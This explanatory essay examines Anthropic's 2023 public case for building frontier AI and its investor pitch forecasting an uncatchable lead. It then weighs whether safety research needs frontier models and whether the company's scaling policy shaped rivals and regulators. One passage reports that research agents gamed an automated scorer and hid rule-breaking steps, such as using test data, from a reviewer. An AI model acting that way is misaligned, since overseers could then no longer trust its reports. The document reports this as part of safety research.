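# Anthropic's case for building frontier AI and its 2023 pitch to investors about an uncatchable lead

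## What did Anthropic tell the public and investors in 2023?

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic, an American AI company, was about two years old and had just begun to offer customers Claude, a family of AI models that can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Two accounts of the company's aims became public within a month of each other. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay dated 8 March, Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is that safety research needs the most advanced AI systems. The press then reported on slides that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to the report, the company predicted in those slides that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch.

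### The company and its money

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, and the group founded Anthropic in early 2021, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Amodei, who became chief executive, told Time that the split was a matter of trust and shared values. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, quoted a former OpenAI employee who thought the leadership's talk of safety often looked like "a fig leaf for business concerns".

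Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its charter and has to weigh that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Willison (2026) noted that the original 2021 certificate, which Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware and shared online, had humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" in place of its long-term benefit. Both versions include developing advanced AI in the purpose, so Anthropic did not begin as a pure research institute and later drift into building models. Neither version specifies how the company should rank against other developers.

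To pay for computers, Anthropic raised money in funding rounds, as other start-ups do. In each round, a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. The rounds are usually named by letter, such as Series A and Series B. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic announced $124 million at its launch and $580 million in its Series B less than a year later. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the Series B in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*. Google invested $300 million in February 2023. Mollman reported that Google got a stake of roughly 10% and that Anthropic also got access to Google's cloud computing.

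### Why each generation of models costs more

The computing power mattered as much as the cash. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago usually no longer is, so a company that wants to stay there has to keep training new ones. Training means running enormous quantities of text through a model and adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that its predictions get better. Engineers measure this work by counting floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic step (adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, say). The total is the model's training compute.

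More compute predictably makes models better. Some of Anthropic's future founders had quantified this relationship in 2019, in what researchers call scaling laws. In a footnote to the March 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that GPT-3 used about 250 times more compute than GPT-2, both early OpenAI models, and guessed that the best models of 2023 used another 50 times more. Together, these amount to an increase of about 12,500 times in roughly four years. The company expected roughly another 1,000-fold increase over the following five years, or about four times more compute each year.

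Chips get cheaper, but nowhere near that fast. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, it buys almost six times as much after five years, and a training run a thousand times larger still costs around 175 times more. On those assumptions, the cost of training a frontier model nearly triples each year. The developer has to pay for the new model before it earns anything, and income from the previous model won't cover the cost unless sales grow just as quickly, so investors provide the rest.

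Money alone did not guarantee access to computing hardware. In April 2023 the large cloud providers were limiting how much hardware their customers could rent, and VentureBeat relayed reports of start-ups that could not find enough specialised machines. On this view, a tie to Google was valuable for access to hardware as well as for funding.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a junior job at the company from October 2022 to May 2023, a period that covers both its public case and its pitch to investors. Vendrov had hoped to help decide how Anthropic should deploy its models for good, but found it pursuing "boring use cases" such as automating customer support. The revenue from these would help Anthropic raise more money, which would pay for bigger models and more research. Vendrov wrote this from memory more than three years later and cautions that it is one person's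 experience.

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion, about 112 times the size of its Series B, in one round at a valuation of $965 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, listed staying "at the research frontier" among the uses of the money in the announcement, which the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026) also published. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the time the company filed to go public that October, it had raised $141 billion in total and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute.

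### The essay of 8 March 2023

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, possibly within a decade. It put the chance of broadly human-level systems in that time at more than 10%. It added that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well, and it worried that races between companies or nations might lead them to release systems that nobody should trust.

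Anthropic justified building such systems despite these worries by arguing that safety research has to work on frontier models, because some dangers, and some of the methods against them, may show up only in large ones. It called this "a major reason Anthropic exists as an organization". Renting another company's model through an API, which lets outside programs send a model questions and get answers back, would not be enough. Researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need the model itself. The company concluded that there had to be an institution that could work with large models and that put safety first. This is the core of what may be called the frontier-presence argument.

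In the essay, Anthropic acknowledged that research on the strongest models might speed up the arrival of the technology that the researchers feared, and wrote that it must make every effort to avoid this. It also warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers stuck with systems "far behind the frontier". It described its strategy as a balancing act between these two risks and gave examples. As a rule, it did not publish research that made models more capable, and in 2022 it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. It promised to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met.

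This argument requires only that a company not be "far behind" the leader. A laboratory whose best model trailed the leader's by a few months could still study most of what the leader could, and Anthropic did not set a goal of coming first in the essay. It even wrote, with apparent approval, that it had begun offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

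### The investor slides reported on 6 April 2023

Four weeks later the technology news site TechCrunch ran a story based on internal Anthropic documents. VentureBeat summarised the story the next day, writing that Anthropic was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen major industries. In May, Sullivan's *Anthropic pulls in another $450 million to build safe AI* identified the source as the company's Series C pitch deck, the slides a company shows investors when asking for money. Anthropic planned to give businesses in the industries it was targeting access to its models through an API.

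The $5 billion was about five times what Anthropic had raised until then. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic wanted the money to build a model far stronger than those then on the market. In its pitch deck, it reportedly told investors that it believed the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would have a lead that nobody could make up in later training cycles.

The forecast refers to "companies", in the plural, so several developers could be in the leading group in 2026 and compete fiercely with one another while those outside it could not catch up. In the reported wording, Anthropic did not predict a single winner or name itself as one of the leading companies, although it obviously hoped to be one, since it was using the forecast to seek $5 billion. The forecast also concerns what happens after 2026. For it to be true, the followers would have to train their next models, and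 perhaps the ones after those, and still fail to close the gap.

The dates make some sense given the company's public projections. If training compute quadrupled each year, the best models of 2025 and 2026 would need between 16 and 64 times as much as the best models of 2023. Few organisations could pay for that, so the leading group would be small, but a rich latecomer might still buy its way in. The lead would last only if being ahead helped a company stay ahead. Anthropic also hinted at this in its March essay, where it said it expected that AI which helps with AI research could make progress "especially swift".

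Similar claims about permanent winners were circulating that month. VentureBeat cited a New York Times story about an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued that the first company to release a product in a new field wins in the long run, even if it is sometimes only weeks ahead. Schillace was talking about launching products, while the claim in Anthropic's deck was about training models, and a company could in principle act on that claim without launching anything early.

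### How good the evidence is

The full deck is not public, and the public knows only what TechCrunch reported, including the few lines it quoted. VentureBeat and Sullivan both credit TechCrunch for the contents, so their articles show that other journalists took the story seriously but do not independently confirm it. Neither article includes a comment from Anthropic on the forecast. The missing slides could considerably change how readers interpret the line about an uncatchable lead, for example if the next slide lists the conditions under which the lead would hold or explains what the company would do with it for the sake of safety.

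Companies make pitch decks to sell shares, and a prediction that the leading AI developers will become uncatchable in 2026 gives investors a strong incentive to buy now. That is a reason to suspect some exaggeration, but a weaker reason to dismiss the forecast altogether. American investors can sue a company that tells them things it does not believe, and the people who wrote the deck had spent years studying how models improve with compute.

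Anthropic closed its Series C in May 2023 at $450 million, less than a tenth of the $5 billion it aimed to raise over two years. The venture capital firm Spark Capital led the round. In public, Anthropic described the purpose of the money in milder terms. Sullivan listed new products, safety research, more staff and help for business customers.

A different pitch deck has since caused confusion. *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked* (Dominguez, 2026) offered newsletter subscribers a ten-slide deck in February 2026 and tied it to the $580 million Series B. By Dominguez's description, the deck emphasized safety and the founders' reputations, and had a waiting list instead of a product. Its date is uncertain because Dominguez places it in late 2022 but also before the Series B, which took place in April of that year. Dominguez also says the company had raised $1 billion, when its announced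 rounds came to about $704 million. The deck is separate from the 2023 pitch, and Dominguez's summary contains nothing like that pitch's forecast about 2025 and 2026.

### Near the front, or out of reach

The slides looked like a betrayal to some readers in 2023. VentureBeat said they might shock anyone who remembered Anthropic as an "AI safety and research" company, though it also recalled that Amodei had talked about the commercial value of the work as early as 2021. The essay and the deck do share the premise that Anthropic has to train very expensive models at or near the limit of what is possible. The deck can even be seen as a way to pay for what the essay describes, much as in Vendrov's loop.

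The essay and the deck differ on how advanced Anthropic's models need to be. According to the essay, safety research needs a model that is close to the best. A company that wanted only this could let a rival go first, or slow down a little when the risks looked bad, and still serve its purpose. But if the deck's forecast is right and the leading group will soon be out of reach, waiting is dangerous, because a company that falls slightly behind may never catch up. A company that joins the leaders in time would also hold a larger advantage than safety research requires. This leaves it unclear whether Anthropic wants to stay near the frontier or to be permanently ahead.

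## Does safety research need the most capable models?

Anthropic thought so in 2023, and in its March essay it gave four reasons:

- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level, and researchers can make little progress on those dangers without such systems to study.
- Many safety methods work only on large models, so nobody can develop or test them on small ones.
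- The worry is about future models, so researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to show it convincingly, and the evidence will probably have to come from large models.

These arguments rest on a more basic claim, that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic admitted that preferring experiment to theory does not by itself require large models, since researchers might have learned all they needed from small ones. The company did not believe this was the case.

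In a footnote, Anthropic named three kinds of work for which renting a model through an API is not enough, and wrote that it had to develop AI systems itself to do them. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal numbers, or weights, to find out how the model arrives at its answers. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. The work itself requires a copy of the weights and the computers to run and retrain the model. Much of the argument depends on the separate question of whether the researcher's employer must also have built the model.

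Dario Amodei defended the position at more length in August 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Dwarkesh Patel asked why safety should be so tied to scale. Amodei's main example was debate, a method he and his colleagues at OpenAI had written about in 2018, in which two AI models argue a question in front of a human judge. He said that having the idea was easy, but that when people tried it, the models argued too poorly for a human to judge them. He thought debate would need frontier models to work, and on some topics, models beyond the frontier. He called scaling and safety "two snakes that are coiled with each other". He considered interpretability a partial exception because it had got a long way without frontier models, though he noted that OpenAI had recently used a very powerful model to help explain how weaker ones work.

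### Strong models as researchers

In that last example, researchers use the powerful model only as a tool for studying the weak one, so they can rent access to a powerful model rather than build their own.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. To imitate this, researchers let a weak model teach a stronger one and measure how much of the student's ability comes through in spite of the poor teaching. The measure is called the performance gap recovered:

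(student taught by the weak model − weak model) ÷ (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was one with four billion. Both are small, and their developer, Alibaba, lets anyone download them.

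Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. The Claude agents, which thought up ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks the agents had not designed it for.

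This is good evidence that some safety work needs very capable models, because a weak model could not have done the agents' job, but it is weak evidence that the work has to be done by a company that builds them. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6 through its API, the Qwen models cost nothing, and the researchers published their code. A university group with $18,000 could have run the experiment once someone else had built Opus 4.6. The problem was also unusually convenient, as Anthropic acknowledged, because the agents could measure their progress with a single number, which isn't possible for most alignment problems.

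Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at Anthropic, had expected models to take over much of this work. *The Checklist* (2024), his personal sketch of what the company would have to get right, divides the future into three chapters. In the first, Anthropic prepares. In the second, AI systems that can stand in for human researchers do a large part of the remaining safety research. By the third, AI is broadly superhuman and the company has already made its most important decisions. On this plan, a laboratory with weak models would lack capable AI researchers as well as up-to-date models to study. It could pay a rival for access to better models, but only for as long as the rival was willing to sell it.

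### Do results from small models carry over?

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better ideas, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The method may still work, because they tested only one idea and suspected that their way of extracting judgments from the model was too crude. But nobody could have learned from the Qwen models that the idea would bring no clear improvement on Sonnet 4. The test required the weights of a Claude model and Anthropic's own training tools, which outsiders did not have. It did not require a frontier model, since Sonnet 4 had come out in May 2025 and was almost a year old.

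*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study from that August, was more successful. It set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents tried to fix these faults in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, with roughly two to seven billion weights each. For every method an agent proposed, it trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests of that fault, measuring how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. The program combined the tests with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if even one of them shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by excelling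 at a single test.

The best methods closed 26% of the distance for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the wording of a goal instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also had agents work on all ten faults at once, in week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, and these runs succeeded too. They then compared the agents' best methods with ideas collected from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents won on every fault the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

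An outside group could have done nearly all of this. The exception was a smaller test in which Chen and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 devise the alignment training for an early, unreleased version of Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model came close to the alignment scores of the finished Opus 4.8. Published recipes for open-weight models use a hundred to a thousand times as many examples in their alignment stages. Only Anthropic could make this experiment possible, because it required further training of an unfinished model near the frontier. The scores cover only the ten faults in the study. Anthropic also noted that nobody had tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of making a commercial model.

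This evidence supports the premise about scale reasonably well. Researchers can find methods cheaply on small models, and many of these methods still work on somewhat larger ones, but one stopped working on a commercial model for reasons its inventors could only guess at. Someone therefore has to test the methods on the most capable models. This testing is much less work than all of safety research, though it may be the most important part.

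### Dangers that small models lack

The problems Chen's agents worked on show that serious dangers do not arise only near human level. Models with a few billion weights will state falsehoods under pressure, flatter users and grab power in simulated scenarios. But these are simple versions of the problem. In 2023 Anthropic worried most about a system that understood its own place in the world well enough to deceive people successfully, or that followed strategies people could not understand. Researchers can learn little about such a system from a tiny model that repeats something false when a user pressures it.

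In the August study, the agents' own behaviour came closest to this worry. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others built training data to resemble the tests. A few concealed a step that broke the rules, such as using test data, so that an automated reviewer would approve the method. Here a capable model was hiding something from its overseer during ordinary work, which supports Anthropic's premise. But the researchers caught it by monitoring what the agents did and reading their code, which did not require the agents' weights.

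Anthropic intended to study the dangers it feared most in small models first, rather than at the frontier. In the same 2023 essay, it planned to deliberately train traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm and measure how the tendencies changed with size. It ruled out doing this with models capable of serious damage.

The case for using frontier models is stronger when the evidence has to convince outsiders. Bowman wanted "smoking gun" demonstrations. As soon as a risk began to show in real models, he thought Anthropic should work hard to demonstrate it rigorously and simply enough for a politician to follow. He conceded that most safety work in 2024 still involved some extrapolation, since the systems that would pose the risks did not exist yet. By April 2026, some of them did. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and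 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, and international warnings followed. Small models could not have supplied that evidence, but AISI gathered it without building frontier models itself.

### How close is close enough?

The four premises concern how capable a model is, whereas "frontier" describes its position relative to other models. Suppose that some danger first appears at a certain level of capability, and count the months from the day the leading laboratory gets there. A laboratory that trails by *k* months reaches the same level *k* months later and then needs *r* months to find a remedy. If the world needs the remedy by month *h*, the laboratory succeeds when

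*k* + *r* ≤ *h*

Suppose the remedy takes 12 months to find. The leader finds it in time if the deadline is at least 12 months away, but a laboratory six months behind needs 18 months, and one two years behind needs 36. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Each month a laboratory is behind delays its remedy by a month, and catching up the last month helps no more than catching up any other. In this example, being first rather than six months behind determines whether the remedy arrives in time only if the deadline falls between 12 and 18 months away.

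The leader can examine a new danger before anyone has released a model that poses it, an advantage the formula leaves out. That is a strong reason for whoever leads to do safety research, but a weaker reason for a safety-minded company to try to lead, because a company that takes the lead by speeding up also makes the danger arise sooner.

The delay can also be expressed as a difference in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores from May 2026 show roughly what a laboratory would have had to work with at the end of that month:

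| Position at the end of May 2026 | Model of that standard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the leader | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159 |
| Six months behind | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153 |
| Using a leading open-weight model | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 152 |
| Two years behind | Between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 126 to 129 |

A six-month lag came to about six points. That is less than the eight or so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's margins of error for the two models in the table overlap. A two-year lag came to 30 points or more. Opus 4.6, which did the research on weak teachers and strong students, scored 155. A laboratory with nothing better than the models of early 2024 could hardly have left nine of them to do independent research for five days, and it could not have seen in its own models the jump in hacking ability that alarmed governments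 that April. The premises are therefore a strong argument against being two years behind but only a weak one against being six months behind. If progress speeds up, a six-month lag will mean a larger gap in capability, and a laboratory will have to stay closer to the frontier.

People inside Anthropic have described the aim in much the same way. Bowman called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the period of preparation, subject to safety rules that might be very demanding. Bowman feared that Anthropic would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it could not find enough compute, botched a major training run or missed a fundamental change in methods. Bowman spoke of being "on or near the lead" only in a passage on keeping research secrets. The piece was not official policy, and Bowman expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

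A year earlier, Patel had asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast what Anthropic would do when its rivals were spending $10 billion, given that the best models of 2023 had cost about $100 million. Amodei answered that Anthropic could work with less advanced models, but he was sceptical that it would learn enough, or fast enough. Or it could find the money and accept the trade-offs, which he thought were better than they looked, partly because of the company's influence on its rivals. Or the danger might by then be serious enough for companies or governments to decide against scaling at full speed. He hoped for that outcome, since it would spare Anthropic the choice. He did not say in this answer that the research required the best model in the world.

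### Could outsiders do the work?

Besides renting a model or building one, researchers can work with a developer that gives them more access than its customers get. Anthropic has given selected safety researchers special access to Claude since 2022, before the model was on sale, and in its March 2023 essay it promised to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The experiment on the unfinished Opus 4.8 is another example. Chen worked on it as a fellow of an Anthropic research programme and listed an address at New York University, and Wen was affiliated with Berkeley. They needed Anthropic's model and computers, but they did not have to found a company. One developer that offered such access could serve many researchers, and governments could require other developers to offer it too.

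This leaves out the owner's interests. A developer that cares little about safety can refuse access, limit it to harmless questions or withdraw it after an embarrassing result, and in 2023 Anthropic had no power to stop OpenAI or Google from doing so. Security is another obstacle. Bowman expected the weights of the most capable systems to become one of the most sought-after resources in history, and every outsider who holds a copy is another person a thief could steal it from. Anthropic also argued in 2023 that research alone was not enough, and that it mattered to have an organisation practised in quickly building the latest safety work into real systems. These reasons for having at least one careful developer near the frontier apply equally well if that developer is in third place.

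Open-weight models are a more recent difficulty for the argument. They allow interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, work that Anthropic wrote it had to develop its own systems to do, and they have come close to the best closed models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading ones had trailed by an average of four months since January. On hacking tasks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in its earlier measurements. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI's newest figures, from the autumn, are slightly less favourable to open-weight models, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled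 furniture.

A laboratory six months behind the leader would thus have owned models hardly better than the open-weight ones its staff could download, with a difference of two points in the May scores. To learn much from its own models that it could not learn from open-weight ones, a company had to trail the leader by less than the open-weight developers did, which in 2026 meant less than about four to seven months. As open-weight models improve, a company that builds its own for research has to stay closer to the leader. Whatever its position, it keeps some advantages, such as access to unfinished versions of its models and the freedom to change their training from the beginning.

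Anthropic's researchers use open-weight models heavily. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that all projects in its fellowship programme used them, though the later Opus 4.8 experiment was an exception. The researchers also chose small models, largely for speed; Wen and colleagues wanted each training run to take less than two hours. Groups with larger budgets can do the same work on much bigger open-weight models.

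Amodei was less enthusiastic about open-weight models in a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position. He agreed that those without dangerous capabilities are useful to researchers, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Developers can hardly monitor how people use open-weight models and cannot take them back. He also argued that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, open-weight models are near the frontier partly because other companies have built stronger models to distill, and safety researchers who use open-weight models depend on those companies too. Without any frontier developers, researchers would then not have near-frontier models to study. But this is a weaker argument for Anthropic in particular, since OpenAI and Google would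 have kept building frontier models anyway.

### If failures come without warning

The argument so far assumes that researchers can learn from powerful systems by trial and error. That is a bad way to learn about a failure that arrives suddenly and does great harm. Language models have gone from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to doing so most of the time after a modest increase in size. If the ability to deceive overseers appeared in the same way, the first model to have it might use it before anyone thought to test for it. Anthropic's claim that large models change unpredictably would then be a reason to stop training bigger models until researchers have learned to predict such changes in existing ones.

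How much weight this argument deserves depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic declined to commit to an answer in 2023 and instead described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, the methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient, and a catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely. Sudden failures are then little to worry about, but frontier safety research is not badly needed either, and Anthropic wrote that the stakes of anything it did would be much lower. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Learning by experiment is most useful in these scenarios, and Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in them.

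In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system far more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent such systems from being developed. But the company also wrote that the worst of these scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. A laboratory in that position would see good test results and take them as permission to continue. The fourth premise, that proof of danger has to come from large models, doesn't help if the proof comes at the same time as the disaster.

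Anthropic's answer rested mainly on interpretability. A model that passes every test of its behaviour may be safe or may only be pretending to be, and the company thought that telling these apart was "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". It also hoped that measuring dangerous tendencies across a range of small models would let it anticipate a sudden change. Both replies require the science to mature before the models do. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog considers it unlikely that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they will know if they have.

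The case for doing safety research at the frontier is therefore good in the intermediate scenarios and poor in the worst ones, where each new model brings the danger nearer and researchers may learn nothing from it until it is too late. Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. To do that, it would have to be able to stop, which Bowman also put on the list. Bowman wrote that the company should prepare to halt the development and deployment of new frontier models until adequate safeguards were ready, with no guarantee of when that would be, and warned that in the worst case such a pause could put the company's survival at risk.

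## Does building frontier models give a company influence over safety?

Anthropic's case for building frontier models rests partly on research and partly on the influence it expects to have over how others build and govern AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses in training to shape its models' values and behaviour, calls the strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. It also says that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence on policy and industry norms.

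In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote little about how this influence would work. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in notes on the essay that it did not discuss how Anthropic would affect other laboratories or why they would pay attention to its safety work. The company and its staff have since described three broad ways it could work. Rivals may copy a safety practice once a successful competitor shows that they can afford it. Governments may listen to the companies that build the systems they want to regulate. Customers and skilled staff may prefer a careful developer, which would force other developers to be more careful.

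### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety policy?

Anthropic calls this copying a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards rather than cut them. Its main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published on 19 September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. For instance, if a model could give someone real help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to keep criminals from stealing its weights and ensure that the version on sale withheld that help even from experts trying to extract it. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause. In the announcement, Anthropic said it hoped other frontier developers would adopt the same system, so that each would have to solve its safety problems before training its next model.

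Amodei described the result at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025. Within a few months, he said, the other companies "all followed suit". The order of events is more complicated:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP; Britain's technology secretary asks the leading companies to publish their safety policies |
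| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is developing a Preparedness Framework |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies in answer to the British request |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
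| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |

OpenAI followed Anthropic after 90 days and Google DeepMind after almost eight months. The frameworks are similar. Google DeepMind (2024) defined "critical capability levels" in four areas, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and planned tests to give early warning of them. If a model got close to a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further work or take other precautions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

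But Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls developing and pitching the idea with METR in 2023, well before he joined Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have taken it from the same people. Anthropic also named emerging government policy as an inspiration in the first version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so companies and governments influenced each other from the start.

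Governments set the deadlines for companies' safety policies. When the six companies published theirs, the British government released a paper recommending "responsible capability scaling". The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that a developer following this approach would decide in advance which risks to monitor and at what level of danger it would slow down or pause. Google DeepMind used the same term to describe the ideas behind its own framework, which it published days before the Seoul summit. At Seoul, the companies without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. When that summit came, OpenAI (2025) listed its framework as progress on promises it had made at earlier summits.

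OpenAI had also done something similar before Anthropic published anything. In October, OpenAI (2023) described a safety board, shared with Microsoft, that had to approve the release of models above a certain capability. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, which came out that March. But in the same statement, OpenAI said it was not calling its new policy a Responsible Scaling Policy because a model can become much more capable through better algorithms, without an increase in scale. The company evidently had the RSP idea in mind five weeks after Anthropic adopted it.

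Anthropic most likely sped up the adoption of safety frameworks, which was already under way. It gave other companies a worked example, and the British government could recommend a practice that some developers had already begun. Without Anthropic, METR would still have promoted the idea and the summits would still have taken place, so frameworks of some kind would probably have appeared, though they might have come later or been vaguer.

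### What only a working business can show

There is better evidence of imitation for a measure that took more work. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky explains why this was hard. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who should be exempt. Partners who sold access to Claude had to run the same protections. He believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to misuse without something very like the RSP, but he is unsure the result was worth all the effort.

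In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had managed this at reasonable cost and that some other companies now use similar classifiers. An evaluator can recommend classifiers, but only a company with paying customers can show that a business can use them and survive. The company also needs models capable enough to be dangerous, because guarding a harmless model teaches it little. This is a good reason for a safety-minded company to be near the frontier, but not to lead. When Anthropic published the RSP, most people in the field considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model available, yet OpenAI still followed with a policy of its own.

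Copying is also limited because companies copy only the precautions they can adopt while staying competitive, and some of the most important ones are far too demanding for that. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND considered that level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. In February 2026, in the same revision that removed its promise to pause, Anthropic recommended some of the stronger measures to the whole industry without committing to adopt them alone.

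Rivals can copy a company's weaker safety commitments as easily as its stronger ones. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the revision to justify weakening their own promises without adding anything in return. They had a better opinion of a new clause in which Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that were more effective than its own and cost about the same. The clause has Anthropic follow rivals in the race to the top as well as lead them, but it too covers only affordable safeguards.

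### Do governments listen to the companies that build AI?

Amodei told governments at Bletchley Park that policies like Anthropic's were "a prototype for" regulation, not a substitute for it (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Companies would try out the rules, and governments would turn the best of them into law.

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* that the largest developers be required to publish a safety framework and their test results, and that lying about compliance be illegal. It suggested exempting smaller firms, perhaps those with annual revenue below about $100 million. One aim was to stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they had been making voluntarily. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams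 and Freund consider the companies' own frameworks a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules.

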